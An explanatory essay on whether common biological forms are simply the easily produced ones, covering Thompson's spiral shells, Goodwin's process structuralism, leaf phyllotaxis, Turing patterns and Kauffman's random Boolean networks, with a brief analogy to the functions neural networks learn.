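# Order for free, spandrels and laws of form: early arguments that common forms are the easily produced ones, and what they teach about neural networks

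## What a frequency-bias argument says

Biologists explain the forms of organisms in two broad ways. One is that natural selection produced a form because it was useful. The other is that the physics and chemistry of growth make some forms easy to produce and others difficult or impossible. In the twentieth century, most biologists looked mainly to selection, but a minority argued for explanations based on growth and physics. Among the best known are the zoologist D'Arcy Thompson, the developmental biologist Brian Goodwin and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. Their work often relies, explicitly or implicitly, on a frequency-bias argument, which holds that a form is common because many different sets of inherited instructions lead to it, and that selection need not have favored it.

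### Genotype, phenotype and the map between them

*Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2021) describes Darwinian evolution as a two-step process. First, mutations, or random changes in the inherited material, create variation, which means new heritable differences among the members of a population. Then natural selection makes the fitter variants, those that leave more offspring, more likely to spread.

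An organism's inherited instructions are its genotype, and the form or behaviour they produce is its phenotype. Mutation changes genotypes while selection acts on phenotypes, so predicting evolution requires knowing the rule that connects them, called the genotype–phenotype map. Development carries out this mapping in an animal, and chemistry does so in a single molecule.

The genetic code is about the simplest map of this kind. Cells read the DNA of a gene three letters at a time, and most of the 64 possible triplets, or codons, stand for one of the 20 amino acids that make up proteins. The number of codons per amino acid varies, from one for methionine to six for serine. Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, works out how this unevenness affects which variants mutation produces. The codon GAT gives aspartate. Two single-letter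 changes turn it into a codon for glutamate, but only one turns it into a codon for valine. If all single-letter changes are equally likely, glutamate turns up as a new variant twice as often as valine, before selection has acted.

The phenotype frequency of a form is the share of all genotypes that produce it. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, write it as F = N_p / N_G, where N_p is the number of genotypes that produce phenotype p and N_G is the number of all genotypes. Serine, with 6 of the 64 codons, has a frequency of about 9%, while methionine has less than 2%.

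### Adaptationism and structuralism

Adaptationism is the view, or the working method, that explains traits mainly as products of natural selection for their function. Structuralism explains form mainly by physical and developmental rules. The dispute between them predates Darwin's theory. In 1830 Georges Cuvier and Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire debated it at the Académie des Sciences in Paris. Cuvier explained an animal's anatomy by the needs of its way of life, while Geoffroy looked for a body plan common to all animals.

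The English anatomist Richard Owen gave structuralism one of its best examples in 1849. A bat's wing, a dugong's fin and a mole's forelimb contain the same bones in the same arrangement, although the bat flies, the dugong swims and the mole digs. Flight therefore doesn't explain why all three have this arrangement. Darwin replied that they inherited the bones from a common ancestor. This explains why they share the arrangement but not why the ancestor had those bones in that order, so adaptationists and structuralists can still disagree about the ancestor.

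In *Structure and Function*, Novick (2023) treats structuralism and adaptationism (which she calls functionalism) as explanatory strategies that biologists can combine, neither of which is always subordinate to the other. She also corrects the common summary that adaptationists derive form from function and structuralists derive function from form. She points out that Owen could not have meant to derive function from form, since his whole case was that one structure serves many functions.

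The two strategies do differ over variation. In 1898 the zoologist Edward Minchin attributed the shapes of the tiny spines in sponges to selection working on "variation in every direction", and Thompson later singled out that sentence as characteristic of the Darwinian view he opposed. If variation goes equally in every direction, then any direction in evolution has to come from selection. A frequency-bias argument starts from the premise that variation goes in some directions more often than others.

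### The three premises

Spelled out, the argument needs three things to be true.

1. The map from settings to outcomes is uneven. A few outcomes have most of the settings, and most outcomes have very few.
2. The search meets outcomes roughly in proportion to their frequency.
3. Whatever sorts the outcomes afterwards does not undo the imbalance.

In biology, the settings are genotypes, the outcomes are phenotypes, and selection sorts among them. Researchers now make the same argument about neural networks. A network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) correspond to a genotype and the function it computes to a phenotype, and randomly chosen parameters produce some functions far more often than others. If training finds functions roughly in proportion to those frequencies, as Dingle and colleagues suggest, then counting parameter settings helps explain which of the many functions that fit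 the training data a network learns.

Suppose an organism has 1,000 possible genotypes, of which 990 produce form A and 10 produce form B. Populations that arrived at genotypes at random would show A 99 times out of 100, even if A and B were equally fit. A naturalist who finds A nearly everywhere therefore need not assume that A has an advantage over B.

The premise that the genotype–phenotype map is uneven is the least disputed one for the systems that biologists have managed to work through. The 2026 review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* lists strong unevenness among the general properties of these maps.

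The search is harder to analyse because real populations mutate the genotypes they already have instead of drawing new ones at random. Schaper and Louis modelled a population of N individuals whose genotypes are L letters long, with a mutation rate μ per letter. If φ is the chance that a mutation turns the current form into form p, then about N L μ φ new individuals with form p appear in each generation, and the median wait for the first one is ln 2 / (N L μ φ) generations. This formula holds for a well-mixed, diverse population. In less diverse populations, another quantity replaces N, but the wait is still proportional to 1/φ. When Schaper and Louis assigned genotypes to forms at random, φ was close to the phenotype frequency F, so a form a hundred times rarer took about a hundred times as long to appear.

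The match between a form's frequency and how often mutation produces it is looser in real molecules. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, folds into shapes that depend on its sequence. For one common shape of 20-letter RNA, about a quarter of the possible shapes, including some frequent ones, could not be reached by any single mutation. So "in proportion to frequency" is a first approximation, and it can fail completely for a particular form and starting point.

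### Does selection undo the imbalance?

For decades most biologists thought that biased mutation could not steer evolution, and they had a calculation to support this. Around 1930 the population geneticists R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane treated mutation and selection as opposing pressures. If mutation keeps producing a harmful variant at rate u and selection removes it with strength s, the variant settles at a frequency of about u/s. If u is one in 100,000 and s is one in 100, that comes to one individual in a thousand. Mutation rates are nearly always much smaller than the strength of selection, so they concluded that selection would overwhelm any bias in mutation.

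The calculation is correct, but it answers a different question. Stoltzfus asks which of two *beneficial* variants a population will adopt when it does not yet have either. A variant has to arise, at some rate u, and it then has to escape chance loss and spread, which it does with a probability roughly proportional to its advantage s. The odds are therefore

P(A) / P(B) = (u_A / u_B) × (s_A / s_B).

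Suppose a population starts from some third form and mutates to each of the thousand genotypes at the same rate. Form A then arises 99 times as often as B. If B has ten times A's advantage, selection multiplies B's odds by ten, and A still wins at odds of nearly ten to one. B needs 99 times A's advantage to have an even chance. Selection is at work throughout, since both forms spread because they are improvements.

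In simulations with populations of 100 and 1,000, the outcomes followed this formula closely, and strengthening selection for both variants together, over a 200-fold range, made no difference. But when the population started with both variants present, even at a frequency of only 0.5% each, the mutation bias had essentially no effect and the fitter variant nearly always won.

Stoltzfus compares two kinds of restaurant. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry takes cherry, regardless of the numbers. At a sushi conveyor that carries five plates of salmon for every plate of tuna, a customer who prefers tuna may well eat more salmon, because the plates come past one at a time. The founders of modern evolutionary theory pictured the gene pool as a buffet that already held whatever variants selection might need. A frequency-bias argument requires variants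 to arrive one at a time, like the plates on the conveyor.

The argument also holds only if the first acceptable form persists. On a smooth fitness landscape with a single peak, biased mutation changes a population's path but not the location of the peak. On a rugged landscape, which has many peaks, the bias can determine which one the population climbs and gets stuck on. Schaper and Louis simulated a small case with 12-letter RNA. Two shapes were fitter than the population's current shape, no single mutation connected the two, and one was about 45 times as easy to reach as the other. The easier shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when the other was considerably fitter.

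There is also evidence from outside simulations, though much of it concerns uneven mutation rates rather than uneven genotype–phenotype maps. Some single-letter changes in DNA, called transitions, happen more often than the rest, called transversions. Stoltzfus and his colleague McCandlish collected cases in which the same adaptive change had evolved repeatedly. Transitions were four to seven times as common as expected in laboratory experiments, and two to three times as common as expected in nature. Critics replied that a mutation bias of this size may be too weak to overcome differences in fitness, and that selection might explain the pattern in another way. Biases in genotype–phenotype maps can be far larger, which helps the argument, but nobody has a general rule for when frequency will outweigh fitness. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), a review of the field, says it may be hard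 to tell which will decide the outcome outside simple models.

### Counting every genotype equally

The figure of 99% for form A came from counting each of the 1,000 genotypes once, but other weightings are possible. If each form is counted once, A's share is one half. If mutation hits each of the ten B genotypes 99 times as often as it hits any A genotype, B arises exactly as often as A. If the population starts at a genotype with twenty mutational neighbours, of which fifteen give A and five give B, B's share of new variants is 25%. The map is the same in all these cases, but the rule for weighting the settings, called the sampling measure, differs.

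Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015), in *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map strongly constrains the evolution*, call the first two rules G-sampling (every genotype is equally likely) and P-sampling (every phenotype is equally likely). For 20-letter RNA, 58% of the sequences fold into 5% of the shapes, so G-sampling picks one of those shapes 58% of the time and P-sampling 5% of the time. G-sampling is the better guide to evolution because mutation acts on sequences rather than directly on shapes, but they caution that evolution does not sample genotypes uniformly either. They use the uniform count because new shapes arise in simulated populations at rates roughly proportional to the number of sequences that fold into them. This finding is about RNA, and one would have to establish it separately for any other system.

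A related worry concerns the word "bias". Fuqua and Vakirlis (2026), in *Emergence Biases in Molecular Evolution*, insist that a bias is always relative to something. Fuqua and colleagues had mutated stretches of DNA that lacked promoter activity, the ability to start the reading of a gene, and found that random DNA gained it about three times as readily as DNA from the bacterium *E. coli*. This result can be described as a bias against new promoters in *E. coli* or a bias towards them in random DNA, and the data fit both descriptions equally well. The biologist Salazar-Ciudad objects to the word altogether, seeing no reason to imagine a space full of forms and then be surprised when development does not fill it. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* replies that "bias" can have a definite meaning, namely that a uniform spread of mutations yields an uneven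 spread of phenotypes.

I think that reply works for strings of letters, which can be counted. It helps less when the settings are continuous, because the mathematics doesn't determine which distribution counts as uniform. If a growth rate can vary between 1 and 100, for example, about 9% of cases fall below 10 when all rates are equally likely, but half do when all *logarithms* of the rate are equally likely.

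### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on development and form have made at least four different claims about why some forms are common and others are missing, and they have not always distinguished these claims from one another.

Suppose nobody has ever seen a form C. It may be impossible, which in the toy example means that none of the 1,000 genotypes produces it. In that case, no amount of selection can establish it. A single living specimen would refute the claim that C is impossible.

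Form B, by contrast, is a variant that development can produce but very rarely does, such as a two-headed mammal. Rarity is a weaker obstacle than impossibility, because a rare form can still spread if it is fit enough. Yet the standard definition of a "developmental constraint", which *The logic of monsters* traces to a joint paper of 1985, covers both a bias in which variants are produced and an absolute limit on them.

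A trait can also be a by-product. Suppose that every genotype for form A also makes a blue pigment, and that selection favours A for its shape. Soon the whole population is blue, even though being blue gave no advantage. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made such by-products famous as "spandrels". This kind of explanation does not depend on how many genotypes produce each form. If selection had favoured B, and the ten B genotypes had made a red pigment, the population would have turned red in the same way.

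Finally, a form or property can be typical of an ensemble, the set of all systems that share some stated features. Kauffman's arguments are mostly of this kind. Stoltzfus notes that the properties that interested Kauffman still appear without differential selection in the model. Whether a form is typical depends on the choice of ensemble and sampling measure, and its typicality does not determine what will arise next in a particular population. In an example Stoltzfus adapts from Walter Fontana's work on RNA, two forms have 13 genotypes each, so they are equally typical. But the current form's genotypes border on those of the first several times as often as on those of the second, so the population is several times as likely to evolve toward the first.

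## Laws of form: D'Arcy Thompson's shells and Brian Goodwin's leaf patterns

D'Arcy Thompson, professor of biology in Dundee, published *On Growth and Form* in 1917. He argued that cells, bones, shells and leaves are pieces of matter, so physical forces shape them just as they shape drops of water and soap films. He called the form of an object a "diagram of forces", meaning that we can infer from a shape the forces that act on it or once did. He concluded that biologists should find out how a form grows before they ask what it is good for.

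Thompson had doubts about natural selection before he wrote the book. In 1894 he told a meeting of the British Association that the many forms and colours of hummingbirds were due merely to laws of growth, and he doubted that the struggle for existence had much to do with them. He was more discreet in the book, and told a correspondent that where it ran against conventional Darwinism, he left readers to draw the moral for themselves.

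Thompson's explanations vary in quality. Stephen Wolfram, in Scientific American's *Are All Fish the Same Shape If You Stretch Them?*, agrees that some cells form hexagons the way closely packed discs do. He is less convinced that jellyfish are shaped like ink drops in water, or that leaves follow the trigonometric curves Thompson fitted to them. The spiral shell is a stronger example, and its mathematics is short.

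### One equation for many shells

A nautilus can only add material at the opening of its shell and cannot reshape what it has already made. Yet an old nautilus's shell looks like an enlarged copy of a young one's. Thompson asked what curve allows this.

Let r be the distance from the centre of the coil to the outer edge of the shell, and θ the angle through which the coil has turned so far. If the shell keeps its shape, a further turn of, say, 10 degrees must always multiply r by the same factor, whether the shell is one centimetre across or twenty. Only an exponential curve has this property:

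r = a · exp(θ cot α)

The constant a is the starting size, and α is the angle at which the curve crosses any straight line from the centre. Because this angle is the same everywhere, mathematicians call the curve an equiangular spiral.

One full turn multiplies r by exp(2π cot α), so how tightly the shell coils depends only on α. At 89° each turn adds only about 12% to r, and the shell looks like a coiled rope. At 80° r triples with each turn, roughly as it does in a nautilus. At 45° r would grow more than 500-fold in a single turn. No real shell would complete that turn, and the result looks like a bowl or one half of a clam.

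The equation leaves less for selection to explain, because no gene has to encode a plan of the spiral. The shell grows into a spiral as long as the animal builds the outer lip of the opening faster than the inner lip, in a constant ratio.

Selection can still influence the shell's shape, because geometry doesn't fix α and a swimming animal may do better with one value than with another. The spiral isn't inevitable either. The equation describes what happens if the shell's proportions stay constant as it grows. In some extinct ammonites, coiled relatives of the squid, the proportions changed during growth and the shells formed hooks or tangles.

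The equation also doesn't show which spirals are common. In 1966 the palaeontologist David Raup used four quantities to describe coiled shells, including those that rise to a point like a snail's. He had a computer draw the possible shells and found that real ones occupy only a small part of the range. The missing shells may be useless, or they may be hard for molluscs to grow. A frequency-bias argument requires evidence that they are hard to grow, which geometry alone can't provide.

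### Fishes on rubber sheets

Thompson's daughter said that at Christmas he used to draw dogs on rubber sheets and stretch them from poodles into dachshunds. He did the same with fishes in the most famous pages of his book. When he drew a fish on squared paper, deformed the squares, and redrew each part in its new position on the grid, the result resembled a different species.

The simplest deformation is a shear, which slides each horizontal line sideways in proportion to its height:

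x′ = x + ky, y′ = y

With one suitable value of k, this turns the outline of a deep-sea hatchetfish, *Argyropelecus*, into something close to that of its relative *Sternoptyx*. Bending the grid lines into curves turns the outline of a porcupinefish into that of an ocean sunfish.

If the eye, the fins and the tail had each changed independently, one smooth distortion would be unlikely to fit them all. A good fit suggests that the parts changed together, perhaps because growth rates shifted gradually from one end of the body to the other. Thompson went further in the second edition of 1942, writing that sudden changes must now and then have produced new types. Both ideas conflict with the view that variations are small and equally likely in every direction.

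Thompson's grids describe a change in shape but don't explain its cause. Each grid compares adults of two living species, neither of which descends from the other, and Thompson identified no force that would produce the shear in his hatchetfish example. The same grid would fit if selection had favoured the new shape, if a single mutation in a growth gene had produced it by accident, or both. Wolfram also points out that the transformations are mathematically rather undefined. Without some limit on the stretching, one can turn any outline into any other, so a successful transformation shows very little.

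### Goodwin, Webster and process structuralism

Brian Goodwin took up Thompson's programme with computers and much more mathematics. He and his colleague Gerry Webster set out their view, called process structuralism, in a 1982 paper, *The origin of species: a structuralist approach*, and later in a book. Its supporters hold that biology has general laws of form, that an organism is a whole whose parts cannot be explained separately, and that genes have no special priority among the causes of development.

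Goodwin's *Biology Is Just a Dance* (1996) compares the growth of an organism with the flow of a liquid. A physicist explains waves and whirlpools by writing down the equations for a fluid and finding which shapes they produce. Goodwin wanted biologists to do the same for living tissue. He granted that mainstream Darwinism explains small adaptations very well, but thought it had not explained how squids, fishes and penguins came to differ.

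In *The evolution of generic forms*, Goodwin (1992) argues that a family tree, however accurate, does not reveal the order behind living forms. He classifies limbs by how they grow, so any limb that grows by certain steps is a tetrapod limb, even if such limbs arose several times from different fishes. Linde Medina, in *Two "EvoDevos"*, contrasts this view with that of Gould, who also emphasized structure but regarded it as a contingent result of history. In the process structuralist view, as Linde Medina describes it, genes stabilize forms that matter has already organized.

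Goodwin's most detailed example is *Acetabularia acetabulum*, a seaweed that lives in shallow water around the Mediterranean. It is a single giant cell with a stalk three to five centimetres tall. As the stalk grows, it puts out rings of delicate branches, called whorls. Later it forms a cap, which makes the reproductive cells. The whorls have no part in reproduction, and they fall off.

In *Morphogenesis and Evolution*, Goodwin describes a model of this cell with only three components: an elastic wall, a thin layer of living material (the cytoplasm) beneath it, and a liquid-filled cavity that presses outwards. Patterns form through a feedback loop. Where free calcium happens to rise, the cytoplasm softens and the pressure stretches it, which releases more calcium and softens it further. The loop stops because calcium spreads out and because the cytoplasm stiffens again once calcium is high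 enough.

In the simulation, a peak of calcium formed at the tip, softened the wall and made the stalk grow. Then the peak opened into a ring and the tip flattened. Goodwin's group had often seen the tips of real algae flatten just before a whorl formed, but had never understood why. When the group disturbed the simulated ring, it broke up into a circle of separate peaks, like the beginnings of a whorl. Other researchers had seen the same sequence of calcium patterns in living cells.

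Goodwin argued that the apparently pointless whorls are "produced not because they are useful but because they are natural". Algae he grew in low-calcium water made no whorls, but they still grew well, and they produced caps once calcium returned to normal. Genes set the model's 26 parameters, most of which could change without much effect on the outcome. His group easily found settings that worked, so he inferred that a large region of the parameter space leads to this form. He took the whorls of the alga's relatives, some twenty living species and many fossil ones, as confirmation.

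This is a frequency-bias argument, but nobody had measured the frequency. Goodwin himself says the size of the region was unknown, and his group had deliberately chosen parameters in the range where patterns can arise. The model couldn't grow a complete whorl, and it produced a swollen end instead of a cap. The relatives are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they may have inherited their whorls from one ancestor, in which case twenty species count as only one instance of whorls evolving. And an alga that does well without whorls in a laboratory dish might still do worse without them in the sea.

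Other critics questioned the claim about genes. *Write up* (Hoagy, 2020), a blog review of Goodwin's 1994 book *How the Leopard Changed Its Spots*, notes that genes control the chemistry that limits a cell's options. If mutations can change the equations as well as the parameters, the limits may be much wider than Goodwin thought. The philosopher Paul Griffiths, quoted on the biology blog Sandwalk, made a related objection. The forms that come naturally to today's organisms may be a tiny subset of those that would come naturally under other developmental systems. History would then explain which developmental system an organism has, and Goodwin's laws would explain only what that system can do. I find this objection hard to answer for *Acetabularia*, because the model begins with a giant cell that already has the right wall, cytoplasm and internal pressure.

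### How a shoot spaces its leaves

Leaves make a better test, because many different plants have the same few arrangements and botanists have counted them. Smith College's *Four Main Types of Phyllotaxis* (phyllotaxis is the botanists' word for leaf arrangement) distinguishes the types as follows:

- **Distichous:** leaves appear one at a time, each on the opposite side of the stem from the last.
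- **Whorled:** two or more leaves appear at the same level, and each group sits over the gaps in the group below.
- **Spiral:** leaves appear one at a time, each at the same angle from the last.
- **Multijugate:** two or more leaves appear at each level, and the groups themselves follow a spiral.

The most common angle between successive leaves in spiral plants is close to 137.5°, the golden angle. It divides the circle into two arcs, the larger about 1.618 times the smaller. The ratio between successive Fibonacci numbers approaches the same value. In the Fibonacci sequence, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and so on, each number is the sum of the two before it.

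If the leaves are numbered from 0 and each one is placed 137.5° further round the stem than the last, leaf 5 lands about 32° to one side of leaf 0, leaf 8 about 20° to the other side, leaf 13 about 12° to the first side, and leaf 21 less than 8° from it. The leaves closest in direction to any given leaf are therefore a Fibonacci number of steps away. People see these neighbours as spirals, so when they count the spirals on a pine cone they usually get numbers such as 8 and 13.

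A plant can produce the angle between successive leaves without measuring it. New leaves start as small bumps around the edge of the growing tip and move away from the tip's centre as the shoot grows. *Fibonacci spirals may not need the golden angle* gives the two classic rules for where the next bump forms. Wilhelm Hofmeister proposed in 1868 that it forms as far as possible from the existing ones. Mary and Robert Snow, who began experimenting on shoots in the 1930s, concluded that it forms as soon as there is enough space. Under both rules, existing leaves keep new ones at a distance.

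Suppose leaf 0 has just formed. Leaf 1 appears opposite, at 180°. What happens next depends on how quickly the leaves follow one another.

If new leaves form slowly, leaf 0 has moved out of range by the time leaf 2 forms. Only leaf 1 affects where leaf 2 goes, so leaf 2 forms opposite it, and the plant ends up with two rows of leaves. If leaves form faster, leaf 0 is still close enough to keep leaf 2 from forming directly in line with it, so leaf 2 forms a little to one side. Leaf 1 is newer and closer, so it has more influence, and leaf 2 ends up nearer to leaf 0. The same process places leaf 3, but the arrangement is now lopsided, so leaf 3 continues around the stem in the same direction. After several leaves the angle settles. The faster the leaves form, the more of the older ones still have an influence, and the closer the angle gets to 137.5°.

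The physicists Stéphane Douady and Yves Couder showed in 1992 that this works without a plant. In *Phyllotaxis as a physical self-organized growth process*, they let drops of magnetic fluid fall at regular intervals into the middle of a dish of oil. A magnetic field turned the drops into small magnets that repelled one another, and drew them outwards, like leaves moving away from the tip. One number, G, described the conditions. It was the speed of the drops multiplied by the time between them, divided by the radius of the central region. When G was large, each drop moved away from the one before it, so successive drops went to opposite sides. As G fell, the drops formed spirals and the angle approached 137.5°.

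The same rules also allow other spirals, including one with an angle of about 99.5°. But when G started high and fell gradually, the system followed the path towards the golden angle. G probably falls in a similar way in a young shoot, since new leaves become smaller relative to the tip as the shoot grows. Fibonacci spirals could therefore be common even if other spirals are possible at many values of G, because most shoots approach those values from above rather than starting at a random one.

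Douady and Couder (1996), in *Phyllotaxis as a Dynamical Self Organizing Process*, turned both classic rules into computer models. The model based on the Snows' rule produced spiral, whorled and multijugate patterns. This makes sense, because a rule about space lets two leaves form at once if there is room for both.

Biologists later found what takes the place of the magnets in plants. In 2000 Didier Reinhardt and colleagues treated tomato shoots with a chemical that blocks the transport of auxin, a plant hormone. The shoots kept growing but stopped making leaves. A small drop of auxin on the side of the tip was enough to make a leaf form there. In 2003 they proposed that existing leaf bumps draw auxin out of the tissue around them, so the next leaf forms where enough auxin remains, which is normally some distance from the others.

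This supports Goodwin on one point, that magnets and hormones can produce the same pattern because they follow the same spacing rule. But plants need genes to follow it. Thale cress with a damaged copy of *PIN1*, a gene for an auxin-transporting protein, grows bare, needle-like flowering stems. In that case the gene does more than adjust the details of a pattern that physics provides.

### Are common leaf patterns just the easy ones?

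In *How the Leopard Changed Its Spots*, Goodwin suggested that the frequencies of leaf arrangements may reflect how probable each developmental path is and have little to do with selection. According to Korthof's (1998) review of the book, which has the same title, Goodwin reported that more than 80% of the 250,000 species of higher plants have spiral leaf arrangements. He thought natural selection would not favor one arrangement over another, since "all may serve well enough for light-gathering by leaves".

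The 80% figure is hard to check. Korthof could find no source for it in the book. Smith College quotes a survey of dicotyledons, a group that includes most broad-leaved plants, in which 50.6% of families had only spiral or multijugate leaves, 14.7% had only whorled leaves and the rest had both. The survey doesn't contradict Goodwin, but it counts families, while he counts species. The daisy family has more than 20,000 species and some families have only a few, so the two counts could differ a lot. Neither count allows for shared ancestry, and a thousand related species may have inherited their spiral from a single ancestor.

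The data are better for plants with spiral or multijugate patterns. Among those in Roger Jean's compilation, which covered 650 species and 12,500 specimens, about 92% had Fibonacci spirals, 6% had a doubled version with two leaves at each level, and 1.5% had the spiral with the 99.5° angle. A theory of developmental probabilities should predict these numbers.

The model Goodwin relied on produced the right leaf patterns but didn't predict their frequencies very well. Korthof complained that Goodwin's book contains no table of predicted and observed frequencies, so readers cannot judge the fit. In 2019, 25 years after the book, Munetaka Sugiyama's team returned to Douady and Couder's equations while trying to explain the unusual leaf pattern of the shrub *Orixa japonica*. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the earlier models assumed a leaf's power to inhibit its neighbours stays constant over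 time. Sugiyama's team let it change with the leaf's age. One of the new models produced the *Orixa* pattern and all the major types, with frequencies closer to those in nature. Unlike earlier models, it predicted that Fibonacci spirals are by far the most common.

The obvious rival explanation is that the arrangement gives leaves more light. A leaf directly above another would shade it, and at the golden angle no leaf is exactly above another. Whitfield's *Angling for more Light* reports a German team's argument that this angle minimizes the shadow each leaf casts on those below.

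*Phyllotaxis*, a later study with computer-simulated plants, tested this idea using both idealized leaves and scans of real ones from two species. The golden angle (137.5°) caught light well, but so did the other angles that occur in spiral plants. If 99.5° catches as much light as 137.5°, light can't explain why 137.5° is some sixty times as common. Other simulations have found that the angle between leaves matters little for light compared with other features of the shoot.

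Light may still help to explain why plants have spirals of some kind, and selection may favour a mechanism that keeps leaves apart. But the evidence favours Goodwin's explanation of which spiral a plant has. Variation within individual plants also supports him, because a single plant sometimes has more than one leaf pattern, and selection among genotypes cannot produce differences between its shoots.

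Okabe, in *The riddle of phyllotaxis*, accepts that selection may have little to do with how often each pattern occurs, but argues that it is needed to explain the accuracy of the angle. In one sunflower head the average was 137.513°, with an uncertainty of 0.003°. Geometry alone seems to allow too wide a range of angles. In an older theory, where leaves press against one another, a shoot with only a few visible spirals could have any angle between 128.5° and 180°, but real shoots stay within a much narrower range.

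Okabe's own explanation is that the golden angle helps a shoot as it lengthens. The leaves of a growing stem shift from their original spiral into nearly vertical rows, and each change of arrangement twists the stem. He calculates that a starting angle of 137.5° minimizes the total burden of these changes on the plant. The idea is ingenious, but the evidence is a calculation, and Okabe concedes that experiments can hardly determine whether the angle is adaptive. His calculation also gives 99.5° as the second-best angle, and only measurements of the actual burden could show whether the difference matters to a plant.

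A fossil has since ruled out the strongest version of Goodwin's view, in which any leafy shoot would have to make Fibonacci spirals. In *Leaves and sporangia developed in rare non-Fibonacci spirals in early leafy plants* (2023), Holly-Anne Turner and colleagues reconstructed shoots of *Asteroxylon mackiei*, a relative of today's clubmosses that lived in Scotland about 407 million years ago. Its leaves and spore capsules grew in spirals, but the numbers of spirals were not consecutive Fibonacci numbers.

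Goodwin's claim was about probabilities, so a rare exception doesn't refute it. But such spirals may have been common in early clubmosses. If they were, the pattern a shoot produces most easily has changed since then, or differs from one group of plants to another. The 92% would then describe the kinds of shoot that happen to have survived, which is close to what Griffiths said about natural forms in general.

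### Turing patterns, fly stripes and fingers

Goodwin noted that his equations for *Acetabularia* belong to the same class as Alan Turing's. Turing cited Thompson in his 1952 paper, *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*. Thompson had described how a zebra's stripes follow the shape of its body, but had not really tried to explain them. Turing showed how a pattern can appear in tissue that starts out the same everywhere.

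The usual version has two substances. An activator promotes its own production and that of an inhibitor, which suppresses the activator. If the inhibitor spreads faster than the activator, a chance rise in the activator grows into a peak, while the inhibitor spreads outward and prevents other peaks from forming nearby. Other peaks can form further away, producing spots or stripes at fairly regular distances.

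A small example shows how much faster the inhibitor has to be. Let u and v be the departures of the activator and the inhibitor from their normal levels, and let them follow

∂u/∂t = u − v + ∇²u

∂v/∂t = 3u − 2v + d∇²v

The ∇² terms describe spreading, and d is how fast the inhibitor spreads relative to the activator. Any disturbance dies away without spreading, but with spreading some ripples grow if d − 2 > 2√d, which requires d to be above about 7.5. At d = 10, ripples between about 8 and 16 units long grow, and all others fade. The chemistry therefore sets the spacing, and a larger piece of tissue should have more stripes rather than wider ones.

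Within about three hours of a fruit fly egg being laid, several genes are active in seven evenly spaced stripes across it. These stripes later guide the formation of the body segments. A Turing mechanism could make this pattern, so the embryo looked like a perfect example of one, and theorists built models on that assumption.

They were wrong. Geneticists examined the DNA next to one of these genes, *even-skipped*, and found separate switches for different stripes. Most make a single stripe, and two make a pair each. The switch for the second stripe responds to four proteins that earlier genes have spread unevenly along the egg. Two of these proteins turn *even-skipped* on across a broad region, and the other two turn it off, one in front of the stripe and one behind it. Other switches use different combinations. The geneticist Michael Akam summed up the emerging picture in a 1989 paper titled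 *Making stripes inelegantly*.

A Turing mechanism makes all its stripes by one process, so it gives no way to remove the second stripe alone. In the fly, changing one switch can do this. Flies' eggs also vary in length, and the longer ones still have seven stripes, but wider, whereas a simple Turing mechanism would add an eighth once the egg was long enough.

This exposed a serious flaw in how structuralists often argued. They would observe a regular pattern, show that a simple physical process could easily make it, and conclude that the process did make it. In the fly, selection had instead assembled a complicated set of switches that produces the same pattern. How often a pattern arises under one mechanism doesn't help explain why an organism has it if the organism uses a different mechanism.

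Structuralists can reply that self-organization produced many forms first, and that genes took over later and made them more reliable, a view Linde Medina describes. The fly's ancestors might then have had self-organizing stripes, which the switches replaced. This could be true, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because finding a genetic programme in a living animal no longer counts against it.

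Turing's mechanism has explained other patterns better. In 1995 Shigeru Kondo and Rihito Asai watched the stripes on growing angelfish. As the fish got bigger, new stripes appeared between the existing ones, which did not simply widen, and the spacing returned to roughly what it had been.

The digits of mice also provide good evidence. In 2012 Rushikesh Sheth and colleagues studied mice that lacked a gene called *Gli3* and already had extra digits, and removed copies of certain *Hox* genes, which help to lay out the body. The more copies they removed, the more digits the mice grew, as many as 14 on one paw, and the digits were thinner and closer together. We would expect this if the genes control the spacing of a Turing pattern. If each digit had its own switch, losing genes should remove particular digits instead of adding more to the same paw.

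Two years later Jelena Raspopovic and colleagues proposed a molecular model that combined *Sox9*, a gene that marks where digits will form, with two families of signalling molecules, BMP and WNT. They used it to predict the effects of blocking either signal, and limb buds in culture changed as predicted. Genes are as important here as in the fly, but in the mouse they adjust the spacing of all the digits together, while the switches in the fly place its stripes one or two at a time.

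## How random Boolean networks produce order without selection

Natural selection assembled the switches that position the fly's stripes. In the 1960s Stuart Kauffman, then a medical student, asked how a large system of genes that control one another would behave if nothing had arranged it. He later wrote that he had bet on finding order "on no good grounds whatsoever".

François Jacob and Jacques Monod had recently discovered that genes in the bacterium *E. coli* turn one another on and off. Their best-known example, which *Random Boolean Networks, Nk Networks* (2006) describes, is a circuit that makes the enzyme for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and no better food is available. Kauffman built his model from logical rules like this one, which has two inputs and can be written as "lactose AND NOT better food".

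### The model

Kauffman introduced the model in *Metabolic stability and epigenesis in randomly constructed genetic nets* (1969). It has N genes, each either on (1) or off (0). Each gene takes inputs from K other genes chosen at random, and a random rule gives its next state for each combination of inputs. The wiring and rules then stay fixed, and all the genes update together at each step.

A rule is a table with one row for each combination of inputs, and each row contains a 0 or a 1. Two inputs, each on or off, give four rows, which allow 2⁴ = 16 rules. Three inputs give eight rows, which allow 2⁸ = 256. In the simplest version of the model, every rule is equally likely. Logic with two values is called Boolean, after the mathematician George Boole, so these systems are called random Boolean networks.

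A network of N genes has 2^N possible states. Each state determines the next, so a network that returns to an earlier state repeats the same sequence of states. The state or cycle of states it ends up in is an attractor, and the attractor's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it.

The cycle need not be short. A network of 100 genes has about 10³⁰ states. At a million state changes per second, a cycle through one millionth of those states would take longer than the age of the universe.

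In *Order for Free*, Kauffman (1996) imagines 10,000 light bulbs, each with two other bulbs as inputs, with random wiring and random switching rules. In his simulations, networks with two inputs per gene soon settled into short cycles, and usually returned to the same cycle after a small disturbance. Most people, including outstanding physicists, would expect chaos instead. Kauffman called this result "order for free", meaning that some of the order in organisms comes from their building blocks, so selection did not have to create it.

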